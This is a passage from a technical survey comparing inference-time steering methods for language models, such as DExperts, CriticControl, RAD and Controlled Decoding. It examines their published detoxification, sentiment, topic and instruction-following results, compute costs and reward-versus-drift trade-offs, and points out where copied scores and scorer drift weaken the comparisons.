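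| Base model | Best-of-N, seconds | With sparse steering, seconds | Best-of-N, GB | With sparse steering, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.52 | 10.65 | 4.16 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.36 | 9.06 | 8.64 | 19.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.48 | 2.73 | 7.03 | 14.57 |

Sparse steering was between 5.5 and 18.9 times as fast as best-of-N but needed about twice the memory, because the scorer was as large as the base model. Best-of-N itself takes a lot of compute, so these speedups don't measure how much steering slows down ordinary generation. The test processed one prompt at a time, which may have favoured sparse steering if best-of-N generated its samples one after another.

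### Carrying the cache between steps

Methods that choose among longer passages can waste time because some implementations append each chosen passage to the prompt and process the whole text again. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each candidate a copy of the base model's cache, then continues from the cache of the candidate the scorer picks.

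In a test on 50 mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and five candidates for each reasoning step, carrying the cache forward cut the average time from 165.40 to 39.08 seconds with the scorer and from 47.62 to 9.72 seconds with random sampling. Even with this caching, using the scorer took about four times as long as random sampling.

Carrying the cache forward instead of rereading the text can also change what the model writes. Rereading may split the words near a passage boundary into different tokens, which changes the model's next-token probabilities. Shen and colleagues argue that rereading can reduce quality as well as waste time.

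Another way to combine predictions is to give one model several output layers and average their logits. In tests, a model with two such layers took 13% longer and used 7% more memory than a model with one. The layers share the rest of the network, which avoids most of the extra time and memory needed to run separate guides, but the shared part has to be fine-tuned, so the base model no longer stays frozen.

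*FastGuide* (2026) reduces computation in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of generating text from left to right. It reuses one set of guidance scores for several tokens but recalculates the model's own logits after each token.

### Training the guide

The guide is trained only once, but the time this takes varies widely. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one GPU to tune the Small expert and anti-expert, and about 16 hours for the Large pair. The non-toxic expert took about 90% of that time because it had nine times as much data as the anti-expert. Training RAD's toxicity scorer involved five passes over 2 million comments, which would take roughly 20 hours at the speed of the Small DExperts models.

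Training the scorer for sparse steering on about 117,000 existing responses took a few hours on an H200, with a method that updates only a small number of added parameters. CriticControl used 90,000 prompts for detoxification, so completing each one once with 20 new tokens would produce 1.8 million tokens. That is far less text than the DExperts models were trained on, but the base model has to generate it one token at a time.

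Liu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison with the computation needed to fine-tune the base model. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for three passes over 63 million tokens of non-toxic text. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of a forward pass, so the Small expert and anti-expert would use less total computation than fine-tuning until the system had generated about 2.2 billion tokens. For the Large pair, the threshold is only about 130 million. This comparison leaves out effectiveness, and DExperts removed more toxicity than the fine-tuned model.

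## Head-to-head results on detoxification, sentiment and topic

No published experiment appears to run an expert pair, a critic and a prefix scorer on the same prompts with the same sampling and scoring, so the evidence consists of partial comparisons. Kim and colleagues compare CriticControl with DExperts on toxicity, with GeDi on sentiment and with FUDGE on topic. Deng and Raffel compare RAD with DExperts and GeDi but leave CriticControl out of their tables. They cite it among methods that train the language model with reinforcement learning, although CriticControl keeps the model frozen. Most of these papers also copy the results of earlier methods instead of running them again, which matters a good deal.

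### The shared detoxification test

The standard detoxification test comes from the DExperts paper, which used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts to test CriticControl.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | Liu and colleagues |
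| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.58 | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | Liu and colleagues |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | Liu and colleagues |
| DExperts, Large pair | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | Liu and colleagues |
| CriticControl | 0.081 | – | 17.02 | Kim and colleagues |

DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) fine-tunes GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, so it is not a steering method. Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was very slow.

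The DExperts paper compares the methods on fairly equal terms. Liu and colleagues ran all of them with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and used GeDi's released toxicity model with the settings its developers recommend. Those settings include a penalty on repeated words, which pushes the model toward less likely words and may account for some of GeDi's high perplexity.

Differences between the methods were smaller in human ratings than in automatic scores. Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 960 pairs of continuations, with 240 pairs comparing DExperts to each of four alternatives. In all four comparisons, raters chose DExperts as less toxic more often than the alternative, but its lead over unguided GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points. Raters found DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent. Each rater compared single continuations, most of which are harmless whichever model wrote them,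 while the automatic toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations.

Kim and colleagues had people compare 200 samples from CriticControl with samples from GPT-2 Large and from DExperts, and took the majority of three votes. The raters judged CriticControl less toxic than both, about as fluent as GPT-2 and more fluent than DExperts. This comparison is the best evidence that a critic can detoxify better than an expert pair, because it does not depend on copied scores. But it tested only one setting of each method, and DExperts has an adjustable strength, $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues found that toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly as they increased $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2.

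### How many continuations, and from which tokens

The automatic comparison between CriticControl and DExperts is weaker than it appears in the table. Kim and colleagues write that they evaluated "a total of 10k generated sentences" for 10,000 prompts, which would mean one continuation per prompt instead of 25.

Kim and colleagues say that they followed the DExperts setup, so they probably sampled 25 continuations per prompt rather than one. The base model's toxicity probability of 0.520 over 25 continuations would correspond to about 3% toxic continuations if every prompt carried the same risk, or more if some prompts are much riskier than others. A rate of 8.1% on single continuations might therefore be no improvement, which would be hard to reconcile with the human ratings.

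With ten continuations per prompt, however, a toxicity probability of 0.081 would correspond to about 0.19 with 25, again assuming equal risk. DExperts would then have the better score.

The perplexities have a more definite problem. Kim and colleagues say they took the results for other methods from the DExperts paper, though the caption of their table credits the FUDGE paper. Most of the figures match those in the DExperts paper, but Kim and colleagues give the unguided model a perplexity of 11.31, while the DExperts paper gives 25.45.

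The lower figure appeared before CriticControl, in a table of toxicity results in *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). The table also gives the same toxicity and diversity figures for the base model that Liu and colleagues reported. Quark fine-tunes a model on its own outputs, sorted by reward. Kim and colleagues cite the paper and may well have copied the lower figure from it.

The toxicity and diversity figures are identical, which suggests that both perplexities were computed on the same text. If so, they must have been calculated differently. Liu and colleagues average the perplexities of the continuations, so a few continuations with very high perplexity can raise the result a lot. For example, perplexities of 10 and 100 average 55, but averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives about 32. Lu and colleagues may have used the second method, but this is a guess.

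Sampling could also explain part of the gap between CriticControl and DExperts. CriticControl chose among the ten most probable tokens, while a nucleus can contain hundreds. When Deng and Raffel ran RAD at a steering strength of $\beta = 10$, increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 50 raised perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86. Tripling $\beta$ with 20 candidates raised it only to 12.69.

The number of candidates had little effect on toxicity in the same experiment. Toxicity probability was 0.076 with 20 candidates and 0.069 with 50. Narrow sampling is therefore a better explanation for CriticControl's fluent text than for its low toxicity.

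Comparing each method with the base figure in its own paper reverses the fluency ranking. Perplexity rises by a factor of 1.50 for CriticControl (from 11.31 to 17.02) and 1.27 for DExperts (from 25.45 to 32.41). The CriticControl factor is doubtful if Kim and colleagues copied the base figure, because that figure would then come from text sampled in another way. The published perplexities do not establish which method produces more fluent text. That would require the perplexity of unguided GPT-2 Large with top-10 sampling, calculated with the same formula.

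### When the toxicity scorer changes

Kim and colleagues published their preprint in December 2022, about a year and a half after the DExperts paper. Perspective API's developers retrain it without announcing every change, and researchers cannot choose an older version. A paper that copies old scores and adds new ones for its own method may therefore compare results from different versions of the API.

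Some of the drift that Pozzobon and colleagues reported came from correcting mistakes. The prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" had a toxicity score of 0.78 in the original data and 0.02 in February 2023. Only 232 of more than 77,000 originally non-toxic prompts became toxic, so nearly all the prompts in the shared test still count as non-toxic.

Changes in the scorer can also alter rankings. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 models in HELM, a public language model benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

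Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods' continuations in May and June 2023. The table sets their results beside the original toxicity probabilities:

| Method | Original toxicity probability | Rescored toxicity probability | Original average maximum | Rescored average maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 0.520 | 0.257 | 0.527 | 0.384 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.240 | 0.520 | 0.376 |
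| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.093 | 0.428 | 0.270 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.055 | 0.363 | 0.242 |
| DExperts, Large pair | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.314 | 0.201 |

Old scores can't be converted into new ones with a single factor. Toxicity probability fell by half for the unguided text but to a sixth of its earlier value for the DExperts text. Average maximum toxicity fell more evenly, by 27% to 37%. The likely reason for the difference is that toxicity probability depends on a cut-off at 0.5. If much of the DExperts text still rated toxic had scored just above the cut-off, a moderate drop in scores would have moved most of it below.

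The order of the five methods stayed the same. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that most of the older methods kept their relative positions, although DAPT improved relative to the others. So DExperts' advantage over GeDi on this test doesn't depend on the version of the scorer.

CriticControl's advantage over DExperts might depend on the version of the toxicity scorer. The DExperts text scores 0.128 with the old version and 0.021 with the mid-2023 version, and CriticControl's 0.081 lies between them. CriticControl was therefore less toxic than DExperts if Kim and colleagues used a scorer close to the old version, but more toxic if their scorer was close to the 2023 version.

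The timing is consistent with both possibilities. Pozzobon and colleagues found large drops in toxicity scores when they rescored results from UDDIA, another detoxification method, that were only a few months old. The scoring may therefore have changed substantially around the time of the CriticControl preprint. Scoring the unguided text and CriticControl's text on the same day would have avoided this uncertainty. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers release their continuations, record the date of scoring and rescore any text they compare with their own.

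Researchers who already have access to Perspective API could still rescore stored continuations, but the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the shared measurement tools that many studies rely on. Future comparisons will need another scorer, preferably one with fixed versions, and will have to rescore every method with it.

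### RAD, DExperts and Rectification on the same scorer

Deng and Raffel's comparison of a prefix scorer and an expert pair on toxicity is the fairest published, because they rescored the outputs. It also includes Rectification, the method in the comparison closest to a critic. Rectification, by Cao and colleagues, is trained to predict the risk that a text will end up toxic, and it changes token probabilities in proportion to that risk.

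| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 0.055 | 0.242 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, Large pair | 0.021 | 0.201 | 32.41 |
| Rectification | 0.014 | 0.180 | 25.12 |
| RAD, β = 30 | 0.026 | 0.211 | 12.69 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.014 | 0.183 | 13.06 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.005 | 0.148 | 13.70 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 19.97 |

All the RAD rows use 20 candidates. RAD's text is slightly more toxic than DExperts' at $\beta = 30$ but slightly less toxic at $\beta = 50$, where it is about level with Rectification, so the ranking depends on the steering strength. The full results include RAD at seven strengths, with both 20 and 50 candidates, but DExperts only at $\alpha = 2.0$. The raw toxicity figures therefore show that RAD can reach very low toxicity, but not whether DExperts could do the same at other strengths.

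The perplexities support RAD less strongly than they appear to, because Deng and Raffel rescored only the toxicity of the earlier methods. The perplexities for DExperts and GeDi come from the DExperts paper, while the unguided model again has the lower figure, 11.31. RAD also samples from fewer tokens than DExperts. With 50 candidates instead of 20, its perplexity rises from 13.06 to 17.62 at $\beta = 50$, and at $\beta = 300$ it reaches 32.84, about the same as DExperts.

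Comparing methods at several guidance strengths is more informative than at one. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* varies $\alpha$ for DExperts and plots toxicity against fluency. RAD-Q, a version of RAD, gives a better trade-off than DExperts. The paper attributes the difference to training, since RAD's scorer learns to predict a reward while the experts learn to model text. This supports Deng and Raffel's ranking, at least for GPT-2 Large. But the comparison omits critics and relies on automatic measures, which favor a guide that has learned to predict the evaluation scorer's toxicity ratings.

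Training data probably does not explain the result, because DExperts, CriticControl and RAD all learned toxicity from the same Jigsaw comments. However, RAD's scorer, unlike the experts in DExperts, also learned from comments that fell between toxic and non-toxic, which may help with continuations near the cut-off.

Deng and Raffel also conclude that RAD matches methods that retrain the language model. The toxicity scores behind this claim come from different years. Lu and colleagues used Perspective API as the reward for training both Quark and a PPO model, and scored the results between January and May 2022. Deng and Raffel kept those scores, 0.035 for Quark and 0.044 for PPO, because training against a newer version of the scorer would have produced different models. That is a sensible reason not to rescore the old text, but it means that RAD and Quark cannot be ranked from these scores.

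### Results on other prompts and a smaller model

GeDi did better than DExperts when Lu and colleagues switched from web text to WritingPrompts, a collection of story openings. Liu and colleagues had not tested these prompts, so Lu and colleagues could not reuse their scores.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 0.610 | 0.572 | 12.99 |
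| DAPT | 0.363 | 0.442 | 38.11 |
| DExperts | 0.156 | 0.343 | 42.53 |
| GeDi | 0.050 | 0.261 | 91.16 |

GeDi's toxicity probability is less than a third of DExperts', but its perplexity is more than twice as high. GeDi may have steered more strongly on these prompts, and a comparison at equal fluency could have a different result. Still, the reversal shows that a ranking from RealToxicityPrompts does not necessarily hold for another kind of text.

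The human ratings in the same paper show a similar reversal to the automatic scores, but only indirectly, because raters compared Quark with each of the other methods and did not compare DExperts with GeDi. On RealToxicityPrompts, they rated Quark less toxic than DExperts in 14% of cases and more toxic in 10%, a lead of 4 points. Quark's lead over GeDi was 9 points. On WritingPrompts, Quark led DExperts by 9 points and GeDi by 5. These gaps are small, and raters often saw no difference between the methods.

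In another replication, DExperts reduced toxicity less than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) tested DExperts, PPLM and DAPT on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning, had the lowest toxicity, and DAPT came second, ahead of DExperts. In the original test, DExperts had beaten DAPT by a wide margin. The smaller base model or differences in implementation may explain the change. Fine-tuning a model of that size on clean text takes little compute, so steering has less of an advantage.

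### Sentiment

Copied scores cause fewer problems on sentiment, because the classifier that scores sentiment in the DExperts experiments is a public DistilBERT model that does not change between papers. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023), for example, reruns DExperts for the toxicity test with Liu and colleagues' code and settings, but copies the DExperts sentiment results from the original paper.

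The main test uses GPT-2 Large, with 25 continuations for each web prompt. The methods in the table aim to produce positive text, and the two middle columns give the percentage of continuations that the classifier rated positive. CTRL is a language model trained to follow control codes, here a code for five-star reviews.

| Method | Negative prompts | Neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
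| Base model, no guide | 0.0 | 50.0 | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 8.7 | 52.7 | 142.11 |
| DAPT | 14.2 | 77.2 | 30.52 |
| CTRL | 18.9 | 61.8 | 43.79 |
| GeDi | 26.8 | 86.0 | 58.41 |
| DExperts, Large pair | 36.4 | 94.5 | 45.83 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 30 | 43.9 | 94.8 | 16.70 |
| RAD, 50 candidates, β = 60 | 63.6 | 97.0 | 39.23 |

DExperts did better than GeDi on both kinds of prompt. The training data does not seem to be the reason, because GeDi's results became 1 to 2 points worse when Liu and colleagues retrained its guide on the film reviews they had used for the experts.

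Human raters also preferred DExperts when Liu and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,200 pairs of outputs. On negative prompts, raters found DExperts more positive, more relevant and more fluent than every alternative. When the goal was to turn positive prompts negative, DExperts won 62% to 78% of comparisons with GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment here, but its text was much less fluent and relevant.

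RAD's lead over DExperts is clearer on positive sentiment than on toxicity. At its strongest setting, it beats DExperts by 27 points on negative prompts. But the comparison favours RAD because its scorer was trained on far more reviews than the experts were, and because Deng and Raffel then tuned the scorer on SST-2, which was also used to train the DistilBERT judge. The experts shared some of this second advantage, since they were trained on reviews from SST-5, a closely related dataset.

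RAD's advantage is less consistent when the goal is negative text. On positive prompts, DExperts left 36.0% of continuations positive and GeDi left 39.6%. With 20 candidate tokens, RAD never got below 44.8%, even at its strongest setting, but with 50 it reached 28.8%. The 20 most likely tokens after a positive prompt probably offer few ways to turn the text negative, and RAD cannot choose any others. On neutral prompts, DExperts was still the best of the three, with 3.8% of continuations positive, compared with 4.5% for RAD at its strongest setting.

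The perplexities again need caution. The papers by Lu and colleagues and by Deng and Raffel both give 11.42 for the unguided model instead of 29.28. They also list DExperts at 25.83 for positive steering, where Liu and colleagues have 45.83. The Small and Medium pairs have perplexities of 42.08 and 43.19, so 25.83 is probably a misprint that one paper copied from the other. The 25.83 figure makes DExperts look more fluent than it was, while the low base figure exaggerates how much DExperts disturbed the text.

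No published results compare CriticControl with DExperts or RAD on sentiment. Kim and colleagues compared it with GeDi on film reviews, where CriticControl made 90% of texts positive and GeDi made 84%. This comparison is better designed than the one on toxicity because both methods used the same base model, a film-review version of GPT-2 Medium, instead of GeDi running on its usual GPT-2 XL. CriticControl's perplexity was 12.97, close to the base model's 11.91, while GeDi's was 38.94.

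Another baseline in that experiment, PPLM, has a suspicious perplexity. It is 142.11, exactly the figure in the DExperts paper, although the base model and prompts are different. Kim and colleagues describe retraining PPLM's classifier for film reviews, but at least this number seems to come from the DExperts experiment.

Human raters did not confirm CriticControl's advantage on sentiment. In 200 comparisons with GeDi, they found each method more positive 35% of the time and saw no difference in the other 30%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to say which of two positive texts is more positive. The test was also small. Raters chose one method over the other in only 140 comparisons, so the tie is compatible with a true preference of up to about 58% for either method.

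The difference in fluency did show up in the ratings, with 42% for CriticControl and 32% for GeDi. CriticControl's reward model was also the automatic judge of sentiment, so the tie in the human ratings deserves more weight than the six-point lead in the automatic scores. The best-supported conclusion is that CriticControl was about as effective as GeDi and produced more fluent text.

CriticControl beat GeDi by 6 points and DExperts beat it by 8 on neutral prompts, but these margins can't be used to rank CriticControl against DExperts because the base models, prompts and classifiers all differ between the papers.

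### Topic

The topic test is the only one that compares a critic with FUDGE. Kim and colleagues report success rates of 0.89 for CriticControl and 0.78 for FUDGE with GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.45 for PPLM. The FUDGE and PPLM figures come from Yang and Klein's paper.

The two success rates therefore come from different judges and possibly different measures. Kim and colleagues used human raters because earlier papers had measured success with lists of topic words. That measure favours methods like FUDGE that try to include words from a list over CriticControl, which does not use a list. If both figures were based on 140 texts, the 11-point gap would probably be too large to be due to chance, but one group of raters may have been more lenient than the other.

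A direct comparison avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues showed people texts from both methods with the same prompt and topic:

| Question | CriticControl | No difference | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which text is more on topic? | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| Which text is more fluent? | 46% | 20% | 34% |

These preferences agree with the success rates and are better evidence for CriticControl. They favor it less strongly than the perplexities do, which are 17.19 for CriticControl and 69.08 for FUDGE. CriticControl chose the most probable token at every step, with a penalty on repetition, which almost automatically produces low perplexity. The two perplexities may also come from different reference models.

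CriticControl's success rate of 0.73 on unseen topics is slightly below FUDGE's 0.78 on the usual seven topics. But CriticControl needed only the name of each new topic, whereas FUDGE needs a word list. A developer who works with many changing topics may therefore prefer CriticControl, even if a well-chosen word list would steer a single topic just as well.

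## Reward gained against drift from the base model

Most of the GPT-2 comparisons test each method at a single steering strength, so their results don't separate the quality of a guide from the effect of that strength. In the hotel example, FUDGE raises the chance of a positive review from 0.62 to 0.70. DExperts at $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 0.81, but its KL divergence from the base model is 0.44, compared with 0.07 for FUDGE. At $\alpha = 0.33$, DExperts matches FUDGE on both drift and the chance of a positive review, so the whole difference came from the steering strength.

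Plotting reward against KL divergence for each method at several steering strengths avoids this problem. If two curves cross, one method suits gentle steering and the other strong steering.

Neither axis measures quality directly. A politer response and a garbled one can be equally far from the base model. A learned reward also becomes less reliable as drift grows, because steering increasingly produces responses that the reward model scores too highly. Mudgal and colleagues therefore focus on KL values below 10, beyond which they expect significant overfitting. At a KL of 10, a typical steered response is already about 22,000 times as probable under the steered model as under the base model.

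### Controlled Decoding on three tasks

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS as the base model and as the starting point for the scorers. They compared the scorers with best-of-K and with three methods that change the model's weights: PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with extra regularization). To draw the curves, they varied $\lambda$ for tokenwise steering, K for blockwise steering and best-of-K, and the penalty on drift for the tuned models.

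| Task | Measure | Ranking at equal drift |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Average length relative to the base model | Best-of-K and blockwise CD-Q about equal, then tokenwise CD-Q and CD-FUDGE, then PPO, DPO and IPO |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Win rate against the base model, judged by PaLM 2-L | Best-of-K, then blockwise CD-Q and CD-FUDGE, with tokenwise steering little better than the tuned models |
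| Summaries of Reddit posts | Win rate against the base model, judged by PaLM 2-L | Best-of-K, then blockwise CD-Q, then IPO |

In the length experiment, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates per block produced about the same length and drift as best-of-50. The KL formulas help explain this, since best-of-50 has a bound of 2.93 and each choice among six blocks adds 0.96, so three choices come to about the same total. Blockwise selection needed only about an eighth as much generated text because it sampled six candidates rather than 50.

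Length is an unusually easy goal for tokenwise steering because the scorer can lengthen a response by making the end-of-text token less probable whenever it is a candidate. Hardly any other token choice matters. Helpfulness depends more on whole passages, which is probably why tokenwise steering did well on length but added little on dialogue.

Best-of-K also had a more accurate scorer on the last two tasks, because it ranks finished responses with the reward model itself, while blockwise steering relies on a prefix scorer. Mudgal and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that best-of-K comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and sequence-level drift. Blockwise steering comes closer to best-of-K than tokenwise steering does, at least on these tasks.

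Mudgal and colleagues measure KL in two ways in these curves. For best-of-K and blockwise steering they plot the upper bound, and for the other methods they compare the log-probabilities of the steered and base models. The bound can only overstate drift, which puts blockwise steering at a disadvantage, so it can't explain blockwise steering's lead over tokenwise steering on dialogue. Plotting sequence-level drift also favours PPO, DPO and IPO, which optimize for it directly, while the tokenwise rule optimizes one token at a time.

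### Adding DPO and fixing the budget

Combining the dialogue scorer with DPO gave the best curve overall, though at higher drift it was only narrowly ahead of blockwise CD-Q on the original model. The gain was mainly in efficiency, since the combination could use 8 candidates per block instead of 32 at a total drift of about 5, and 4 instead of 32 for a win rate of about 70%. To get this reduction, the developer has to tune the base model instead of leaving it frozen.

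Mudgal and colleagues estimated the drift of the combination by adding the drift of the DPO model to the bound for blockwise selection. This sum is not an upper bound. Blockwise selection favours high-reward responses, which are probably the ones whose probability DPO had raised most, so the true total may be higher. A more exact measurement could erase the combination's narrow lead at higher drift.

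The responses also seem to have been short. Each choice among 32 blocks adds about 2.5 to the bound, so a total drift of 5 corresponds to two blocks. If the blocks had 32 tokens, the largest size tested, a typical response had no more than about 64 tokens. A 320-token response would involve ten choices and raise the bound to 25, far beyond the range in these experiments. A developer who wants long chat responses with the same drift would have to use fewer candidates or longer blocks.

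A DPO model generates one response at a time, while blockwise steering with K candidates generates K times as much text. Mudgal and colleagues therefore had the DPO model also generate K responses and kept the best. When the reward was response length, blockwise CD-Q still had the better tradeoff between reward and drift at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that blockwise CD-Q is strictly better than DPO even at equal throughput.

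The dialogue result is less favourable, with blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K about equal when both used DPO as the base model and K = 4. The fixed-budget advantage therefore holds for response length, the goal for which the scorer's predictions were most reliable. The budget counts only generated responses, not the work of scoring them.

None of these experiments includes DExperts, proxy-tuning or any other expert-based method, and CriticControl and GeDi appear only in the discussion of related work. Adding an expert pair to the curves would be easy. A researcher could vary $\alpha$ and calculate the drift exactly at each step, since the decoder already has both the steered and the base probabilities.

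### Logit arithmetic beside a learned value function

The most direct comparison between logit arithmetic and a learned value function comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who developed Integrated Value Guidance. They used two guides, a tuned model with its reference model and a prefix scorer trained with the CD-FUDGE loss. The first supplies an implicit value through the ratio of their probabilities, and the second predicts an explicit one. Each guide can reweight individual tokens or choose among blocks:

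- **Tokens:** the implicit guide multiplies the base probability by $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, which is proxy-tuning with an adjustable strength. The explicit guide multiplies it by $\exp(\beta V)$, as in Controlled Decoding.
- **Blocks:** a beam search keeps W unfinished responses, samples K continuations of L tokens for each, and keeps the W with the highest values.

The first tests used GPT-2 Small guides to steer GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL towards positive film reviews and good summaries of Reddit posts. A separate "gold" reward model produced the preferences for training the guides and also scored the results, so the tests measured how well each guide had recovered a known reward.

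Using the explicit value to choose among blocks clearly improved results on both tasks, and using the implicit value improved them less. For choosing single tokens, the implicit value substantially improved sentiment, while the explicit value had almost no effect. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on one word, such as "like" in place of "dislike", while a summary depends more on context. Their full method, which uses the implicit value for tokens and the explicit value for blocks, had the highest reward on both tasks.

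The block search used W = 4 and K = 4, so it compared 16 continuations at a time, the same number as the best-of-16 baseline. Tokenwise steering generated only one response, but its result is the best from four values of $\beta$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues do not report KL divergence, so the highest reward may also have come with the most drift from the base model.

They repeated the comparison with larger models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the instruction-following test from the ByteSampler experiment. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, and are corrected for its preference for long answers. The base models were already instruction-tuned.

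For the "Tulu" guides, the implicit value came from a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model before and after DPO, and the explicit value from a public reward model based on Llama 3. For the "Ultra" guides, both values came from Llama 2 7B and the same preference data, UltraFeedback. Win rates are in percent:

| Base model and guides | No guide | Implicit, tokens | Implicit, blocks | Explicit, blocks | Implicit tokens and explicit blocks |
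|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Tulu | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, Tulu | 16.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Tulu | 25.6 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ultra | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, Ultra | 16.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Ultra | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
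| Mixtral 8x7B, Ultra | 25.6 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

Logit arithmetic alone, in the "Implicit, tokens" column, raised the win rate by an average of 0.1 points. Choosing blocks with the same implicit value raised it by 2.5 points, and choosing them with the explicit value raised it by 5.1. Adding logit arithmetic to the explicit block search helped in five of the eight rows, and the average gain over all eight was 0.9 points. With 805 prompts, a difference of a point or two in a single row may be due to chance, but the explicit value beat the implicit one in every row when used to choose blocks.

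The Ultra rows compare the two kinds of value more fairly because both guides started from the same model and used the same preference data. On blocks, the explicit value led by an average of 2.3 points with the Ultra guides and 2.8 with the Tulu guides, so the stronger Tulu reward model does not explain most of the advantage.

Logit arithmetic produced only a tiny gain here because it can transfer only the difference between its guide models, which was small and partly redundant. The Tulu models differ only by DPO, and the base models could already follow instructions. Proxy-tuning had closed most of the gap between an untuned Llama 2 70B and its chat version, but in that experiment the two small models differed by the full effect of chat tuning, and the large model had received none of that tuning.

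Response length accounts for part of the remaining improvement. Without the length correction, logit arithmetic raised the win rate by an average of 0.8 points. Two reward models also scored its responses higher than the unguided ones in all eight rows. An experiment that used only those reward models would have shown a consistent improvement, but it almost disappears in the length-corrected win rate.

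Applying the explicit value to single tokens lowered the reward scores of some models' responses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give no GPT-4 Turbo win rates for these responses, but they report scores from two reward models, Starling-RM-34B and UltraRM-13B. With the Tulu guide, Mistral 7B's Starling-RM-34B score fell from −5.72 to −11.12, while Llama 2 7B's barely changed. The UltraRM-13B scores followed the same pattern. Both base models used the same steering strength, which the researchers had selected on Llama 2 7B. A lower strength might have prevented the drop on Mistral 7B, and a curve with several strengths would have shown whether it did.

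Token-level and block-level methods also need different amounts of computation. With W = 2 and K = 2, block search generates four continuations at once, which takes more than four times the base model's computation. Logit arithmetic on Llama 2 70B with two 7B guides takes about 1.2 times for one response. Yet block search was faster in a timing test with one prompt at a time, because the GPU could process the four continuations together and the scorer ran only once every 30 tokens. On a busy server with little spare capacity, logit arithmetic would probably be more efficient.

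The fairest comparison for block search is best-of-N with the explicit value. It raised the win rate by 2.7 points on average, about half the gain from explicit block search. The appendix gives N as 4, the same number of samples as block search, although a figure caption gives 16. In either case, explicit block search did better in every row with no more samples. This agrees with Mudgal and colleagues' length result but not with their dialogue result, where best-of-K stayed ahead. One difference is that best-of-N used the prefix scorer here, while Mudgal and colleagues' best-of-K used the more accurate reward model.

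### A scorer that distinguishes between tokens

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* suggests why explicit values often have little effect on the choice of a single token. The CD-FUDGE loss gives every prefix of a response the same target, the final reward. In the paper's tests, scorers trained this way assigned almost the same value to every prefix after the first few tokens. Such a scorer can still distinguish a good response from a bad one, but it gives little basis for choosing the next token.

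The paper's alternative asks only that the average of the predictions over a response match the reward:

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(s_t) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The scorer can now give a low value to one passage and a high value to another. The loss doesn't require the lower values to fall on the worse passages, just as the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require accurate scores for unfinished text. The trained scorers nevertheless lowered their values where the researchers had damaged a response, so they had learned more than the loss guarantees.

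The experiment used 100 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, and scorers as large as the base models steered every token. Each number is an average score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better. Transfer Q\* completes the response after each candidate token and scores the result.

| Base model and prompts | No guide | ARGS | Transfer Q\* | Scorer, same target for every prefix | Scorer, average matches the reward |
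|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
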